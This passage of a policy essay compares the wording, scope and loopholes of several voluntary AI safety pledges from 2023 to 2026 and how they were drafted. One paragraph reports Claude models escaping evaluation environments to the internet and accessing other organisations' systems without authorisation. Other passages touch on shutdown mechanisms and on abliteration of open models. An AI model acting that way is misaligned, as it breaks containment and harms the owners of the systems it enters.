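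Under the July scope, the pledge would have required almost nothing of most of the September group. A company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could have kept releasing improved models without having to red-team them or publish reports on them. The September scope instead compares each new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company", so the same company's next flagship would be in scope, however far behind the industry it was.

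| New model | In scope in July? | In scope in September? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company's model that beats GPT-4 and everything else | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's best model so far, still weaker than GPT-4 | No | Yes |
| A smaller, cheaper version of a company's best model | No | No |
| An image generator that beats DALL-E 2, from a company whose best model is a language model | Yes | Doubtful |

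A company's own best model can't be better than the industry's best, so a model that passed the July test would normally pass the September test too. Image generators are an exception because the July text named DALL-E 2 as a separate point of comparison for images. OpenAI accordingly treated DALL-E 3 as "within the scope of our voluntary commitments", and Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) likewise called DALL-E 3 "a new frontier model". The September text has no separate comparison for images, so OpenAI would have had to ask whether DALL-E 3 was "overall more powerful" than GPT-4, a comparison poorly suited to an image generator. Read literally, the September scope is wider for companies behind the frontier but may be narrower for those that make several kinds of model. This possible narrowing matters most for commitment 5, which is entirely about AI-made sound and images.

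Neither version makes clear what "current" means. If it means at the date of signing, the July threshold stays at GPT-4. Nearly every large language model that the leading companies now release exceeds that threshold, so the two versions now have roughly the same scope. If it means at the date of each release, the July text covers only models more powerful than any already released. The list of named models favours the first reading. No one specified a benchmark for "overall more powerful" either, so a company could decide for itself whether a borderline model qualified.

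On balance, the eight newcomers took on more under the September text than they would have under the July one. Under the July text, a company behind the frontier would have committed to little beyond commitments 2, 7 and 8 and some general promises about research. Under the September text, it commits to outside red-teaming, protection for the weights, a bounty for people who report flaws and a public report for its next flagship model, although it can drop tests it considers irrelevant. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which each new signatory weakens the text. The new scope resembles the rule that each firm goes one step above its own level, since every company is measured against itself, but it only determines when the duties apply and doesn't make them stricter.

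Differences between the companies' business models are a better explanation for the changes. The new preamble acknowledges that companies have different roles, and "use case" is a term from the business of selling software. But the drafters never assigned a duty to any particular role. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the pledge for giving the same commitments to companies in different parts of the supply chain. Wang, Huang and colleagues noted that stronger security for model weights seems an odd request to make of a company that largely doesn't develop models. They recommended writing separate commitments for specific companies or for each layer of the supply chain.

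### Who signed which version

Nobody seems to have established publicly whether the first seven companies adopted the September text. OpenAI's own copy of the pledge, *Moving AI governance forward*, still has the July wording and scope. In August 2025, Anthropic listed the White House commitments among those it was working towards, without specifying a version. When Apple joined in July 2024, the White House announced only that the company had signed "the voluntary commitments". The version matters a lot for Apple, because under the July scope it would have had few concrete duties unless it built a model better than everyone else's.

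If the first seven companies stayed with the July text, the White House had two overlapping pledges that could treat similar models differently. Amazon could release a model weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it, while Cohere, a much smaller company, would have to red-team a similar model if it was Cohere's best so far. The first seven would also never have had to agree to the changes, so the September text would not be evidence of what they would have accepted.

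We also can't tell from the two texts who asked for each change. In July 2023 Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the attention the pledge gave to self-replicating models, which Bender attributed to hype about artificial general intelligence. Bender said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that Nvidia and IBM didn't play "that game so much", and that this might be part of the reason they hadn't signed. Seven weeks later both companies signed a version that still listed self-replication, but only "where relevant". Those words could have been a concession to the two companies, but an official could equally have added them unprompted after realising that much of the list made no sense for Adobe.

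### Grading the eight commitments

Most of the loose wording was already there in July, when only seven companies had signed. The grades below are for precision alone. They assume an outsider with full access to a company's records, because a duty can be precise even if the public can't check whether the company is meeting it.

| Commitment | Most exact part | Loosest part | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
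| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | A bounty, contest or prize, or a place for AI in an existing bug bounty programme | No minimum reward | High |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | An insider-threat detection programme; access only for staff who need it | "Appropriately secure environment" | Fairly high |
| 6. Report publicly on new models | A report on each significant release, with safety tests and limitations | Companies may withhold what it would not be "responsible" to disclose | Fairly high |
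| 1. Red-team models | Independent experts take part; five areas of risk | "Significant attention"; no pass mark | Medium |
| 5. Label AI-made sound and images | The label identifies the service or model | No date by which labelling must start | Medium |
| 2. Share information | Create or join a forum | "Work toward" sharing | Low |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | None | "Support" research and education | Low |
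| 7. Research societal risks | None | "Commit generally" to five broad aims | Very low |

An insider-threat programme looks for staff or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. A company either has one or doesn't. The text calls for a "robust" programme, which is vague, but it also calls for protection consistent with what the company gives its most valuable trade secrets, and an auditor could compare the two. A company with poor security all round could pass that comparison, but that is a weakness in how much the text demands, not in how precisely it is worded.

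Commitment 2 is headed "Work toward information sharing", so a company that had shared nothing after three years could say it was still working toward it. The duty to create or join a forum is specific, but a company can join one without sharing any information.

Commitment 7 is even vaguer. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and to advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks. It is hard to think of an act that would clearly break this commitment. Wang and colleagues called it the clearest example of vague wording in the pledge. They observed that "protecting children" could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. When they scored the companies, they gave Meta the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption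 on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation there.

The same study gives a rough measure of how much the vagueness matters. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of them independently answered every question for all 16 companies. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%). About half the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed roughly half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, though companies' uneven documentation also contributed.

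Commitment 5 is flawed because it sets no deadline for developing a watermark, a hidden signal in a file that marks it as AI-made. Companies must label content from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company that never finishes its watermark never has to label anything. The commitment is otherwise fairly detailed, and even exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

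### How much was new

Critics complained in the first week that the companies had promised to do what they were already doing. Most of the points were vague enough for everyone "to declare success without doing much that they don't already do", according to the opening letter in The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the companies already red-teamed their models and that the pledge didn't specify what the tests would involve. A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo for the companies "in some cases", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

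OpenAI's own account mostly supports the critics. Before it signed, OpenAI had published reports on GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 similar to those commitment 6 requires. Outside testers had also checked whether GPT-4 could help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether its use of tools posed risks, and whether it could replicate itself. These are the first four items on the July list, in the same order. OpenAI wrote the account in October 2023, so it may have arranged its past work to match the pledge, but the tests came before GPT-4's release in March. Labelling was newer to OpenAI, which in October was still considering techniques and testing a tool to recognise DALL-E 3's images.

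Companies also had their own reasons to keep some of the more exact promises. Fist noted that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, which gave a company a strong financial incentive to protect its weights. But Fist warned that security on paper could fall well short of what the risks required, and wanted companies to have a way to prove they had done enough.

### What the companies left out

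Some of the most important criticism was about missing clauses. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments don't tie the decision to release a model to the results of red-teaming. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the commitments. They also noted that the announcement mentioned labelling AI-made "content", while the detailed text covered only sound and images. They couldn't tell whether written text was left out because of technical or political obstacles.

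The most contentious omission was a rule on when a company may openly release model weights. The commitments require companies to protect only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 the same week, and within a day someone had posted a version without its safeguards, according to Paul Scharre of CNAS, who called the fact sheet's ambiguous line on releasing weights a "gaping hole". Ee and O'Brien found the omission unsurprising, since the companies disagreed about open release.

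Bender suggested to Tech Brew that the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. The case of open release suggests that a known disagreement may instead leave a gap in the text. The vaguest commitments, 7 and 8, concern causes that no company would publicly oppose, such as protecting children and curing cancer. They may be vague because nobody cared enough to make them precise. But a precise promise to protect children might have required Meta to scan private messages, so the general wording could have spared a company a burdensome duty even there.

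## Text comparison: what Seoul and the 2026 pledges leave to each signatory

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 repeat all eight White House commitments, in the same order, in one long sentence. The companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", but the list of practices omits nearly all the detail in the White House text. The bounty for people who report flaws becomes a promise to "incentivize" such reports, and the five areas of risk for red-teaming become "severe and novel threats". The promise to "work toward information sharing" no longer specifies who would share what with whom.

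Nine of the sixteen original Seoul companies had already signed the longer White House text, so Seoul's summary of it added nothing for them. Of the two versions, the other seven (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai) took on only the summary. In AGORA's copy, eight numbered paragraphs follow the summary and add duties about severe risks that the White House text never had. Without those paragraphs, Seoul would be a clear case of a text getting looser as the group grew.

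### Seoul, paragraph by paragraph

| Paragraph | What it fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | An assessment before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training; whether to consider evaluations by outsiders |
| II. Set thresholds | Limits beyond which a risk is intolerable, and checks on how close a model is to them | Where the limits lie; whether to consult the home government |
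| III. Explain safeguards | An account of how the company will choose and apply them | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| IV. Act on the thresholds | A written process; no development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below the limits | The judgement of how much risk remains |
| V. Keep investing | Little that anyone could check | How much to invest |
| VI. Organise internally | Assigned roles and responsibilities | What counts as "sufficient resources" |
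| VII. Be open | Public information on how the company carries out I to VI | What to withhold as risky or commercially sensitive; what to share in private |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | A statement of what outsiders do | Whether outsiders do anything |

Paragraph IV goes further than anything in the 2023 text, which did not tie a model's release to test results. Under Paragraph IV, a company will continue with a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk that low, the company will not develop or deploy the model.

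The eight paragraphs state the main commitments as things the companies "will" do, but much of the detail is only what they "should" do. For example, the companies will set thresholds, which "should" come with an explanation and specific examples of intolerable situations. The sentence on checking the thresholds also uses "should": "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Because it doesn't specify who should be able to assess this, a company could satisfy it with a limit that only its own staff can check.

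Most of the qualifiers in the Seoul commitments concern outsiders. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. One use covers risk assessment before and during training. The other three cover whether a company considers evaluations such as those by independent testers, consults its home government about thresholds, and shares with trusted parties what it won't publish. Paragraph VIII, on the role of governments, academics and the public, adds "how, if at all". That wording is precise but requires very little, since a company could answer fully by saying that these groups have no role.

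Immature science can't explain this pattern, because a company can send a document to a government office without solving any measurement problem. Companies that wanted to limit outside scrutiny would have written the text this way, but drafters who had to allow for very different governments might have done the same. The first sixteen companies came from six countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, and some of their home governments may have had no office able to assess a model.

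The exception in paragraph VII lets a company withhold commercial information only if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company is therefore supposed to weigh the public's interest against its own, but it makes that judgment itself, and an outsider who hasn't seen the withheld information can't check it.

The definition of "frontier AI" may excuse more companies than any of these qualifiers. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company well behind the leaders has no such model, so it must publish a safety framework but has nothing yet to apply it to. Fewer companies had therefore taken on an immediate duty than the sixteen signatures suggested, although a lagging company's framework would start to apply if the company caught up. The July 2023 White House text had a similar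 scope, but the September version replaced it with a comparison to each company's own best model.

### Limits that each company sets for itself

Letting each company set its own threshold allows a sponsor to collect many signatures without making the duty vague. A hypothetical test might score, from 0 to 100, how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies A, B and C would each stop or add safeguards if a model scored above a certain limit, and the strictest limits they would accept are 30, 60 and 95 respectively.

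| Type of pledge | Limit for A | Limit for B | Limit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit that all three accept | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| One limit, without C | 60 | 60 | None |
| Self-set limits | 30 | 60 | 95 |

Each company's self-set limit is at least as strict as the one it would have under either common pledge, and all three limits are exact. C's lax limit is also public, so customers and journalists can compare it with A's.

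The last row holds only if each company picks the strictest limit it could accept. Unlike the members of Gilligan's treaty, C doesn't have to bargain over its duty, so it could choose a limit that is precise but has no depth, such as 100, which no model can exceed, and never break its promise.

*A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* (Freese, 2026), a short post on a personal blog, describes the conflict of interest in leaving these decisions to each signatory. The same company defines the threshold, evaluates whether a model has crossed it, bears the cost of stopping and decides what happens next. Freese would still rather have such commitments than not. They may work well while safety and profit favor the same choice, but they are tested when keeping the promise means delaying a product or falling behind a rival.

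The Seoul text gives some protection against useless limits. A company that chose 100 should explain how it arrived at that number and give examples of what it would consider intolerable, which could be embarrassing. It should also seek input from "trusted actors", a term the text mostly doesn't define.

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare because a company may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where it deploys the model. Suppose a model can explain how to make a pathogen, but a filter blocks nearly all such answers. The model could exceed one company's limit on capability but stay within another's limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. A reader of both frameworks would struggle to tell which limit is stricter.

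A limit that requires nothing today can still be meaningful. If the best models now score 40, B's limit of 60 has no effect yet but will start to constrain B as models improve. However, the preamble allows companies' approaches to "evolve" with the science as long as they publish the change and their reasons. B could raise its limit to 80 a month before releasing a model that scores 65, explain why, and still comply with the text. This seems a more serious weakness than a lax first limit, because a company can raise its limit after learning what the old limit would require.

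### The Joint Commitment

Trump published the American pledge on 29 September 2026 as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because that is the president's preferred name for the technology. The term usually refers only to future machines far more capable than people. The four layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

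Most of the accord is about who checks whom, but it includes one promise about results. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This promise is fairly precise, since a single intrusion would break it. It is also deep, because three of the six signatories had already disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. However, an attack that a user asked for is arguably "intended", so the promise may cover accidents but not misuse.

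Mascellino's clause-by-clause account contains no "as appropriate". The accord is loose in other ways:

- The companies "should" establish the four layers, where the Seoul companies "will" carry out their main duties. The difference may not matter much, because the accord adds that the signatories have committed to the measures whether or not they become law.
- The outsider in the third layer may be an "auditor or evaluator". An auditor typically checks that a company's controls work as described, while an evaluator often tests the model itself, so two companies could buy quite different services.
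- The internal team and the board committee are to see that the company fixes any problems they learn of, with no time limit.

The accord also has no rule about when a company must stop. A company could hire its auditor, receive a damning report, and release the model while working on the problem.

The December deadlines made the text more exact but did not settle what the auditor will measure. Stan's list includes one item that the companies must announce, a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, due on 31 December. A month later, each company is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. Unless something else replaces them, the auditor will judge each company against standards that it wrote for itself, so the accord also has a form of self-set threshold. The auditor is also due a month before the standards. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet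 regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce a common standard.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, and "almost like a constitution". In practice, the accord created no regulatory requirements and left the companies to police themselves. Trump's reason, quoted by Duball, was that it's "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That is hard to reconcile with the third layer, in which an outsider examines the controls on those same models. LaCasse calls the December dates "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

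Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that the accord set out a path to a self-regulation standard and was in many ways a positive step, though it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. For someone who prefers self-regulation to law, the missing penalties are not a defect, but the missing detail is still a problem, because companies can't hold each other to a standard they haven't defined.

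### The Paris Call

Two consecutive sentences of the Paris Call, in the Dutch government's copy, differ sharply in how much they leave open.

In the first, developers of frontier models commit to support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators. The qualifier before the promise, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", seems to govern whether a company supports an evaluation. The one after it, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", seems to govern how the company does so. "Support" is also loose, since it could mean anything from giving testers full access to a model to answering their emails.

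The words "existing practices" weaken the sentence most. A company whose existing practice is to give outsiders no access can keep doing so and still comply. On that reading, the wording itself requires no change from any company. A more charitable reading is that the phrase protects agreements companies already have with evaluators or government institutes.

In the second sentence, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment covers training and internal use, so it applies to models the public never sees. Its only real limit is "within their control", which excludes copies of an open model running on other people's computers. That limit is reasonable because no company could switch those copies off, and it matters to signatories such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have released model weights.

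Companies accept the shutdown duty almost without conditions but attach many to outside evaluation. The burden on companies explains this difference better than technical difficulty does, since a shutdown mechanism that works reliably against a capable AI agent may be harder to build than an outside evaluation is to arrange. Outside evaluators see an unreleased product and may report unwelcome findings, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off in some sense. The shutdown clause also requires only that the mechanism exists. It sets no conditions under which a company must use the mechanism, and it lists "restrictions" among its examples, so a way to cut off some of a model's access might be enough.

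The evaluation clause is more puzzling when read with an earlier passage, in which all the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The earlier passage has no qualifiers, so a government that wants outside testing can quote it, while a company that doesn't can quote the later clause. This looks like constructive ambiguity, though different people may have drafted the two paragraphs. When two clauses conflict, lawyers often prefer the specific one to the general one, which would favour the company. The earlier commitment also gives companies nothing to comply with in a country whose authorities have set no safety standards.

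The verbs are weaker where the signatories' business interests conflict. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk from abliteration (altering an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests) and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open release. The 2023 White House text did not mention open release, so this is some progress, but it describes the disagreement without settling it. Elsewhere, developers "recognize the importance" that internal governance "must mandate" real-time monitoring and red-teaming, and the first phrase removes most of the force of the second. On reporting serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

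Some promises are more definite. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, with no exception for commercial secrets, though without specifying when or to whom. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. None of these commitments has a date. The text also doesn't define a frontier model, so a company such as Synthesia, which makes AI video, could reasonably conclude that the clauses for frontier developers don't apply to it.

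### Who signed in Paris

The published lists differ partly because governments kept signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and says the declaration "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article for The Next Web, lists the same governments and companies. The Dutch page, dated a day after the signing, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

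The Dutch list has only nine companies and lacks Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the other two lists. New endorsements can't explain that difference. Sakana may have withdrawn, or somebody may have left it out by mistake.

The texts also differ by two words. In the Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version lacks "and verification". Canada posted its version about an hour before the French presidency did, so the words may have been added late. They create no duty, because the sentence only describes what the participants had agreed was important.

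### Macron's case and CeSIA's criticism

Macron's case for the Call rests on its broad participation. About fifty people took part, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of AI laboratories, and the preamble states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that Macron said participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. In a post after the meeting, which Stanciuc quotes in French, Macron referred to commitments from everyone on these priorities.

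That description is much firmer than the text, at least on evaluation. A reader of the post would expect independent and public testing, but the developers' clause lets companies decide when and how to support testing. The sponsor also could not get every signature it might have wanted. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

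CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc's article adds that the Call sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA's earlier newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, explained the group's preference for common limits and proposed an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which develops safety standards and carries out inspections. CeSIA accepted that data centres differ from nuclear plants but thought some of the same checks could apply to both. The new body could set common red lines and verify that developers respected them. CeSIA thinks companies are bound to abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles.

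"Lacks teeth" and "no shared limits" are separate complaints. A joint limit with an exact number would answer only the second, although it would let outsiders identify a company that broke it. CeSIA's proposed treaty would answer both, but states would have to agree on the red lines, and a reluctant state can weaken a treaty just as a reluctant company can weaken a pledge. The treaty's advantage is that a government that joins can bind companies that would never have volunteered. It would do little about American or Chinese developers while their governments stayed out.

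### Did the smallest group write the tightest text?

| | Seoul | Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
| How alike they are | Six countries at first; cloud providers, a phone maker and frontier developers | All American; mostly frontier developers, plus a chip designer | Several countries; frontier developers, open-model companies and a video company |
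| Main qualifiers | Four uses of "as appropriate"; "how, if at all"; an exception for commercial information | "Should" throughout, but no "as appropriate" in Mascellino's account | Two sets on outside evaluation; almost none on shutdown |
| Deadlines | One, for publishing the framework | None in September; five in December, one of them only an aim | None |
| Easiest duty to check | Publish a framework with thresholds | Hire an auditor | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format |
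| Who sets the risk limit | Each company | Each company, through its internal standards | National authorities, where they have standards |
| Rule for stopping | Yes, at the company's own limit | No | No, only a duty to be able to stop |

With its December deadlines, the Joint Commitment is the most exact of the three about what companies must do and when. In September it had no dates, and the Seoul text was arguably tighter because it had a deadline, a public document and a rule for stopping. The Paris Call is the loosest on most of these measures even though its group of companies was much smaller than Seoul's, so group size alone is a poor guide to how loosely a pledge is worded.

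The theory predicts the order fairly well if governments are counted too. The Paris Call then has eighteen parties (nine governments and nine companies), Seoul has sixteen and Washington has six, all of them companies. The two host governments at Seoul are left out because they announced the pledge but took on no duties under it. But the Canadian list gives Paris six governments and ten companies, the same total as Seoul. Because the result depends on which list is used, this comparison is a weak test of the theory.

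Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence, because three texts would still fall into exact order of group size one time in six if size had no effect. The three pledges also had different sponsors, came from different years and responded to different worries. The Joint Commitment's promise about hacking, for example, followed a series of incidents that nobody at Seoul had to deal with.

Comparing texts signed by the same companies is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted an outside auditor in September 2026, apparently without qualifiers, and six weeks later signed the heavily qualified Paris clause on outside evaluation. The two positions are compatible, because auditing a company's controls is less of a burden than testing its models. But the qualifiers could equally have come from the other Paris signatories or the hosts.

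The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a stronger example. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories, and the first four had also signed the Joint Commitment. Yet in the principles the companies promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", which is much harder to check than a date for hiring an auditor. Companies that had just agreed to deadlines in Washington were evidently willing to sign something far vaguer in Britain, so a good part of the difference must come from the text's purpose or its drafters.

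The missing rule for stopping is the hardest omission to blame on a reluctant signatory. All six companies in the Joint Commitment had signed the Seoul text by February 2025, so each had already promised to follow such a rule. They are a smaller and more similar group than the Seoul signatories, yet their text omits the promise. The companies may have become less willing since then, the drafters may have seen no need to repeat the promise, or competition law may have discouraged a joint limit on releases. But a sponsor that didn't want to slow AI development would also have left the rule out.

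## Drafting records: who held the pen and what precision cost

No draft of any of the four pledges appears to be public. Accounts of how companies and governments negotiated them come from official remarks, company statements and reporters' anonymous sources. Most of these accounts concern the Joint Commitment. Two other texts help fill the gap. One is a voluntary US framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finished in August 2026 and has not published. The other is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafts are public.

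| Text | First draft by | Known commenters | Time taken | Public drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Unknown; the White House coordinated | Unknown | 11 weeks from a White House meeting with four AI chief executives | None |
| Seoul | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| US testing framework | Administration officials | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 60 days | None, and no final text |
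| Joint Commitment | Mark Zuckerberg | Jensen Huang, administration officials | 5 days | None |
| Paris Call | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| EU Code | Independent experts | Nearly 1,000 participants | About 9 months | Three |

### The White House talks of 2023

On the day of the first announcement, 21 July 2023, a New York Times report called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and added that every company could interpret them differently. The report also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. It makes two separate criticisms, that the rules are shallow and that they are ambiguous. The reporters made both in their own voice, without citing a draft or anyone who had taken part in the talks, so the report is a judgement of the finished text and not evidence of how it was drafted. The Star-Advertiser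 headline mentions pressure from the White House, but the article doesn't describe any.

They also could have chosen a better example. They wrote that the companies had promised strict cybersecurity around their models with "no specificity about what that means", but the cybersecurity commitment is one of the more exact of the eight.

OpenAI described the process as "coordinated by the White House", which suggests that officials at least managed the text. On 4 May 2023 the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss AI, but not Meta. Fortune (2023) reported an official's explanation that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space". Eleven weeks later Meta was one of the seven signatories.

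Meta's arrival matters because the pledge has no rule on releasing model weights openly, which Meta was doing that same week. If officials drafted such a rule for the first four companies and removed it when Meta joined, this would be a clear case of a reluctant company weakening a text. If they never drafted one, Meta's presence does little to explain why the rule is missing. A draft from May or June 2023 could show which happened. Meta may also have been in the drafting talks from the start, since its lawyers could have taken part even though the company missed one meeting of chief executives.

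Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* listed other subjects missing from the pledge: privacy rights, openness about training data, payment for the creators of that data, and the effects on jobs. Nobody has revealed whether officials asked for any of these. A duty to pay for training data would have been expensive for every developer in the group, so it could have been left out even if no single company was especially unwilling.

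The same article partly supports the view that nobody knew enough to be exact. Arati Prabhakar, then the president's science adviser, said it was "a bad place to be in" that the White House had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. That is a good reason for a pledge to set no safety threshold, but it doesn't explain why the White House also couldn't give a timeline for companies to report on their progress.

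### Seoul and Paris

No participant seems to have published an account of who wrote the Seoul text, but the British government had already published its central idea. In October 2023, before the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government listed nine possible safety processes for frontier companies. Under one of them, "responsible capability scaling", each company would set its own risk thresholds and plan what to do on reaching them. The Seoul pledge asked for much the same seven months later.

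One of the two sponsors had endorsed self-set thresholds before most of the sixteen companies were involved, so the thresholds are unlikely to have been a late concession to a reluctant signatory. The idea was not purely the sponsor's, because Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023. British officials may have chosen this approach because they knew leading companies would accept it.

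Even less is recorded about how the Paris Call was drafted. The fifty or so participants included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, all on video, according to Stanciuc. Staff had presumably settled most of the wording beforehand, because a group like that doesn't write two layers of qualifiers into a clause on outside evaluation in one day. The only possible sign of a late change is the two words missing from the Canadian copy.

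### The testing framework that the White House kept secret

The US testing framework grew out of a dispute over a presidential order. In May 2026 the administration was preparing an order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models but no licensing regime. The White House shelved it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. They won by appealing to officials who wanted AI to move faster, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI supported the order, according to one of these sources.

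The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compared the revised order Trump signed on 2 June with the May draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The administration gave up 60 of the 76 days between its draft and the industry request.

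This is a rare look at bargaining over a number, and the compromise replaced "90 days" with "up to 30" rather than "a reasonable period". Because 30 days is a maximum, it restrains the government more than the companies. A developer could give the government three days and still comply.

The order directed a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model counts as covered. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, pointed out that the NSA's director makes the final decision about each model, instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Officials had 60 days to write the framework, which sets the terms on which companies take part.

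Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but would not describe its contents or name a starting date. The framework should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders and intellectual property, and should identify the partners who get early access. The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework, which *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the current draft. It is unclear whether they could still change anything.

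The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios didn't claim the framework was classified, and said only that officials weren't going to "broadcast" every unclassified document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Pressure to publish grew over the autumn:

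- In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the text, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies got, as Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted.
- In October Democrats in Washington pressed the White House for answers, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still couldn't establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.
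- By early November the administration had refused to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The framework shows that exact wording is not enough for public accountability. The NSA and a company that knows the threshold can tell whether the company's model is covered, but a journalist can't, because the number is secret. The public also can't tell whether the rest of the framework is exact. It could be full of phrases like "as appropriate", which, according to Axios, the order itself uses for deciding which developers learn the threshold.

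Part of it could reasonably be kept secret. Published test questions can end up in training data, and hostile governments might learn what the NSA worries about from a published threshold for hacking skill. Neither reason applies to the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

The public is shut out, so checking depends on officials, whose independence is now in some doubt. The signed order had added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI centre to report informally to a White House office.

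"Voluntary" also needs some qualification here. Forlini reports that the government used export controls in June to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. Developers deciding whether to join the framework know the government can do this.

### Five days in September

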